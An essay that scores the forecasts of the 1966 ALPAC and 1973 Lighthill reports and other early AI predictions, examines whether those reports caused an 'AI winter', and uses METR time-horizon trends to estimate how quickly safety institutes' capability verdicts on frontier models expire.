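WMT, the annual machine translation competition, subtitled its 2024 findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". For 2025 it chose harder texts because the old ones no longer separated the best systems. Quality is still uneven, particularly for languages with little text online, but a scientist can now get a useful English version of a Russian paper without an editor.

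The price has fallen even more. At $10 for a million tokens of output, a language model translates 1,000 Russian words for about two cents. JPRS charged the equivalent of $21.60 in 1964. If readers need no extra time to read the machine's translation, the reading cost in ALPAC's formula is zero, and the machine is cheaper however many people read it.

### ALPAC's forecasts and its advice on funding

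ALPAC's finding about quality was sound, although the scientists at Oak Ridge showed that its standard for "useful" was too high. Its short forecast was also right if it meant translation as good as a person's. J. C. R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin of Bunker-Ramo, which had built one of the four sampled systems, agreed despite their stake in the technology. According to the National Academy of Sciences, they told the committee they would not advise their companies to set up a translation service.

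The committee's long-term forecast is harder to score because it gave no date. The committee saw no "predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and Systran was in service four years later. The committee also printed the view of Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT. Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, though he thought nobody could say when, and he expected it to be economical because computers were improving so quickly. This was probably the best long-term forecast in the report. His argument that a machine would first have to "understand" the text was weaker, because he gave no test of understanding and IBM's statistical program became useful without anything most people would call understanding.

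The committee's advice on funding was partly right. The methods that eventually worked needed cheap computing and millions of translated sentences in digital form, and neither existed in 1966. More money for the existing groups would mostly have paid for more grammar rules. The advice to develop computer aids for translators also turned out well, since professional translators came to rely on term banks and stored translations. The first of the nine recommendations was to support practical methods of evaluation. In 2002 IBM researchers introduced BLEU, which automatically scores a translation by how many word sequences it shares with human translations. It let researchers compare many versions of a system cheaply, and progress in statistical translation depended heavily on such comparisons.

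But Systran and Météo show that a modest programme aimed at undemanding readers or narrow subjects could have produced useful systems within about ten years. The committee did not recommend one because it judged success by the needs of American officials, who could already hire translators. It wrote that its attitude might have been different had it found a pressing need. The transformer is a poor argument against the committee, because it appeared 51 years later at a private company and could not have justified a grant in 1966.

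### Lighthill on chess, search and robots

Lighthill's general description of AI in 1972 was fair in several places. He called progress in speech recognition and machine translation very disappointing, which was true at the time. He was also roughly right about how strong chess programs were, but he was wrong about what limited them.

The Scottish chess master David Levy, whom Lighthill thanked for information, bet McCarthy and others in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the deciding match in 1978, losing one game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

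Deep Blue is also a test of Lighthill's claim that the combinatorial explosion cancels the benefit of faster computers. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. With 30 legal moves at each turn and ideal pruning, a program that examines 1,000 positions a second can look nearly seven moves ahead in three minutes, while one as fast as Deep Blue can look about 14 moves ahead. A computer 200,000 times faster gained only about seven moves, as Lighthill's argument would suggest. But those seven moves accounted for much of the difference between a club player and a world champion. Lighthill was right about the mathematics but underestimated how much a few extra moves would improve play.

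People wrote Deep Blue's scoring formula with help from grandmasters, so Lighthill could still have credited its intelligence to them. That became much harder in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. Within hours it was beating the strongest conventional program. Lighthill's premise that the knowledge in a program comes from people had been a good description for about forty years.

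His forecast that the general-purpose robot was a mirage has held up better. In 1973 Edinburgh's robot Freddy assembled a toy car from a heap of parts, which was impressive, but people had to prepare it for those parts first. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities and companies sell humanoid robots, but none of these machines can do the range of manual work that an unskilled person can. The forecast had no deadline, however, so each further year without such a robot is only slightly more evidence that it was right.

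Lighthill also expected AI to split within 25 years into parts that belonged with neighbouring subjects. By 1997 this had partly happened, with researchers in vision, speech and robotics holding their own conferences. The field has since come back together, because neural networks now work for all three.

The success of neural networks counts against both sides of the 1973 dispute. Lighthill thought nothing useful would bridge automation and the study of the brain, but neural networks did. They grew largely out of models of the brain and mind, which he had put in category C and praised, and owed little to the robots his critics defended. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972 under Longuet-Higgins, who thought AI's main value lay in explaining the mind. A council that consistently followed Lighthill's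 preferences would have funded some of the right people, but to understand the brain and mind rather than to advance automation.

### The promises of AI's advocates

The researchers Lighthill doubted had a worse record. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that it would be technically possible in "much less than 25 years" to replace people in every function in organisations. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes this forecast in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). Simon also expected machines to match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within a decade, and both forecasts failed by a wide margin.

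Haigh points out that people also made overconfident forecasts in other areas of computing, such as graphics and databases, but engineers eventually exceeded those forecasts. An advocate's enthusiasm was therefore weak evidence for or against a forecast. A better sign was whether the forecaster could say what was still missing, as Yngve did.

The table scores the main claims. A score of "partly right" means that the answer depends on a reasonable choice of standard.

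| Source | Part | Claim | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966 | Finding | No useful unedited translation of general scientific text | Mostly right | Quality was poor, but some scientists found it useful |
| ALPAC | Short forecast | Quick success "very unlikely" | Right | No system matched human translators within five years |
| ALPAC | Long forecast | No predictable prospect of useful translation | Partly right | Rough translation was in service by 1970, good translation took decades |
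| ALPAC | Recommendation | Fund linguistics, evaluation and aids for translators | Partly right | The aids and evaluation paid off, but ALPAC overlooked modest uses |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Finding | Programs depend on knowledge that people supply | Right | His critics agreed |
| Lighthill | Finding | The scoring formula matters most in chess | Wrong | Programs usually lost because they missed the right line of play |
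| Lighthill | Long forecast | Search will defeat general methods | Mostly wrong | Pruning, faster computers and learning made search very effective |
| Lighthill | Long forecast | The general-purpose robot is a mirage | Right so far | No deadline |
| Lighthill | Long forecast | AI will split up within 25 years | Partly right | It did to some extent, then reunited |
| Lighthill | Recommendation | Little support for the bridge category | Probably wrong | General methods proved valuable, though robots were not the main source |
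| Dostert, 1954 | Short forecast | Translation in important areas in three to five years | Wrong | Georgetown still needed editors in 1962 |
| Simon, 1960 | Long forecast | Machines able to replace people in all functions before 1985 | Wrong | Not close |
| McCarthy, 1968 | Long forecast | A program will beat Levy by 1978 | Wrong | Levy won |
| Yngve, 1966 | Long forecast | Automatic translation will some day be feasible and cheap | Right | No date, but he gave a reason for the fall in cost |
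| DARPA study group, 1971 | Short forecast | Narrow speech targets achievable in five years | Right | Harpy met them in 1976 |
| Planners of the 1980s | Long forecast | National programmes will produce intelligent machines | Mostly wrong | Components improved, but nobody built the promised whole |

The sceptics scored better than the enthusiasts on forecasts of up to about 25 years, and worse after that. This is partly because most of the claims were about whether something difficult would happen soon, and a person who always answers no to such questions will usually be right. ALPAC deserves more credit than such a person, because it supported its forecast with measurements.

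### Whether the two reports caused an AI winter

Many histories blame the ALPAC and Lighthill reports for an "AI winter", a long fall in funding and interest that they usually date from 1974 to 1980. If a report caused such a fall, funding must have dropped after people could read it, and mainly in the field it criticised.

Much of the decline in American machine translation came before the ALPAC report. Hutchins lists projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan that ended in 1962 and one at Harvard that ended in 1964. Georgetown, whose system ALPAC criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued after the report, the first until 1972 and the second until 1975. The funding agencies had apparently begun to lose patience before they asked for the report, so the same disappointment may explain both the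 report and some of the cuts.

Hutchins warns against exaggerating ALPAC's effect, but concludes that it ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made interest in the field almost shameful. Canada, which needed French and English versions of the same text every day, paid for Météo during this period. This suggests that the American cuts did not simply reflect technical limits.

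The field was so exposed because it relied heavily on military funding. According to the report's funding appendix, the Air Force, Navy and Army provided $11.9 million of the roughly $20 million that ALPAC counted, about 60%. The appendix doesn't name the recipients and covers only the years before the report, so it cannot show which groups lost grants afterwards. Hutchins's lower estimate of spending on translation research implies that about half of the military money paid for other things, mainly computer equipment.

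On 27 July 1966, four months before publication, Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy's committee on science and public policy, wrote that the report, "read in isolation", might end support for computational linguistics as well. He therefore forwarded Pierce's request for $2.5 to $3 million a year for that field, enough for four or five large centres. The $20 million already spent had averaged $2 million a year, so following ALPAC's advice in full would have increased spending on language and computers. But the request appeared only in a letter at the front, and none of the nine recommendations at the end mentioned it. Brooks's letter is evidence only of what he feared, though there is little sign that the government built centres on that scale.

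The case that Lighthill damaged British AI is fairly strong. An overview attached to an online copy of the volume by Lighthill and colleagues describes an almost decade-long "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and the research council. The next major effort began with a review meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey programme. Agar also notes that historians have considered Lighthill's criticisms a major cause of the slowdown.

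However, the overview gives no annual grant totals, so it doesn't show whether spending fell by 20% or 80%, or how much of the fall was outside Edinburgh. But the work continued. In 1977 David Warren and his colleagues at Edinburgh described a fast compiler for Prolog, a logic programming language, that ran on the type of American computer the laboratory had wanted in 1972. Japan later chose logic programming as the basis of its Fifth Generation machines.

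Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The letters Agar found do not prove that intention. If Haigh is right, the report was more a result of the council's decision than its cause.

Haigh's main evidence against a general AI winter is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English books throughout the 1970s.

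These figures are better evidence of interest than of funding, because a student can join a society without a grant. They are also weak evidence about Britain, since the ACM is an American body. Haigh accepts that the few laboratories with large DARPA contracts may have suffered, and he thinks Congress's restrictions on military research mattered more than Lighthill. People at those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which may be why histories describe their bad years as if the whole field had shared them.

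The evidence fits two local declines better than one worldwide AI winter. ALPAC worsened the decline in American machine translation, and Lighthill worsened the one in basic British AI research. Historians agree that funding collapsed more generally in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems failed, but both reports were more than ten years old by then.

### METR's time horizons

ALPAC's finding stayed roughly true for years, which gave officials time to act on it. A finding about frontier models may become outdated within months. The best-known measure of their pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form of this curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

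p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where h is the horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so an experienced employee would often need less time. A model's chance of success also varies across tasks at its horizon and isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks of similar length and always failed another third.

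METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put the best model's time horizon at about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by 20 November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is closer to three and a half working days, though Faisal (2026) describes it as about a working week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

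If the trend continues, the horizon after m months will be

27 × 2^(m/3.6) hours.

That is about 86 hours after six months and about 272 after a year. Using only the first and last measurements gives a slightly slower pace of about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months, which would make the six-month figure 76 hours.

### Working out an expiry date

Suppose an institute concludes that a certain misuse is out of reach because it would require a model to complete an 80-hour task. If L is that limit, h the current horizon and D the doubling time, the verdict expires after

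D × log₂(L / h)

months. The table gives the result from 20 November 2026 for METR's pace, for a slower one close to the average from 2019 to 2025, and for a faster one.

| Task length the verdict relies on | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, a working week | 4.0 months | 2.0 months | 1.4 months |
| 80 hours, two weeks | 11 months | 5.6 months | 3.9 months |
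| 160 hours, four weeks | 18 months | 9.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 2,000 hours, about a year | 43 months | 22 months | 16 months |

For the shorter limits, an error in the starting horizon can matter more than an error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time moves the expiry of the 80-hour verdict by about two and a half weeks, while a 2.3-fold error in the horizon moves it by more than four months. The verdict could therefore expire after 1.3 months or after 10.

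Other corrections partly cancel each other out. Counting the attempts that people failed raises the horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertainty about task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any figure from 0 to 60%.

The measurement is least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that its results above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks extend the range, but according to Faisal most of their human times are also estimates.

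Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to grow from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes. Some of the earlier growth in horizons was therefore easier than it looked, but the problem matters less for the trend over the next six months.

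### What could break the trend

Progress could slow if developers run short of computing power or money. Some of the recent pace probably comes from developers spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, and that share cannot grow for ever. Progress could also speed up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier based on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

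The trend may also hold for checkable tasks but give officials little evidence about other work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 borderline on the design task, up from a year earlier, when every model was clearly below that level. But there are too few such tasks to calculate a reliable doubling time.

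*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the forecast horizon is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at roughly 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Even if OpenAI's horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about 18 months to reach an eight-hour working day, and Naam finds that the internal horizon is growing more slowly than the forecasts.

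Naam's comparison shows that a single expiry date cannot cover verdicts about every use of a model. A verdict about hacking, where a program can check success, will probably expire much sooner than one about running a research department. The comparison does not refute METR, which has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Employees may also give models jobs that no one could finish from the instructions.

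### Retesting

Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows the danger of declaring a judgment outdated too early. In January, her median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that this already looked much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66), up from five for the best model in January. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original median, and the trend implies about 35 by the end of December. The tasks have changed, so the comparison is rough, but her first forecast now looks better than her correction.

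Because a fixed model's weights stay the same, a verdict about it lasts until somebody finds a better way to use the model or its safeguards change. A verdict that no public model can do something stops being true as soon as one can, and an institute may learn of that only after the model's release.

The central estimate of the 80-hour verdict's expiry date is about 10 May 2027. If the true horizon is 2.3 times METR's estimate, the date is about 30 December 2026. An official who would suffer badly from a missed danger should plan for the earlier date and allow time for the test. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, so an institute working to the earlier date would have to start by mid-December.

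Retesting everything this often would be expensive. An institute could run a short set of tasks on every major release and repeat the full evaluation only when a model passes a warning mark set well below the limit, such as a horizon of 40 hours for an 80-hour limit. At the doubling rate METR measured, a model would go from the mark to the limit in 3.6 months. The mark has to be lower if the institute and the government need longer to test, decide and act.

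The delays of the older reviews would be far too long for such a schedule. ALPAC's main finding was still valid after a 15-month wait for publication, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about 18-fold over that wait, from 27 hours to nearly 500. A verdict on frontier models should therefore include the test date, the publication date and the result that would invalidate it early.
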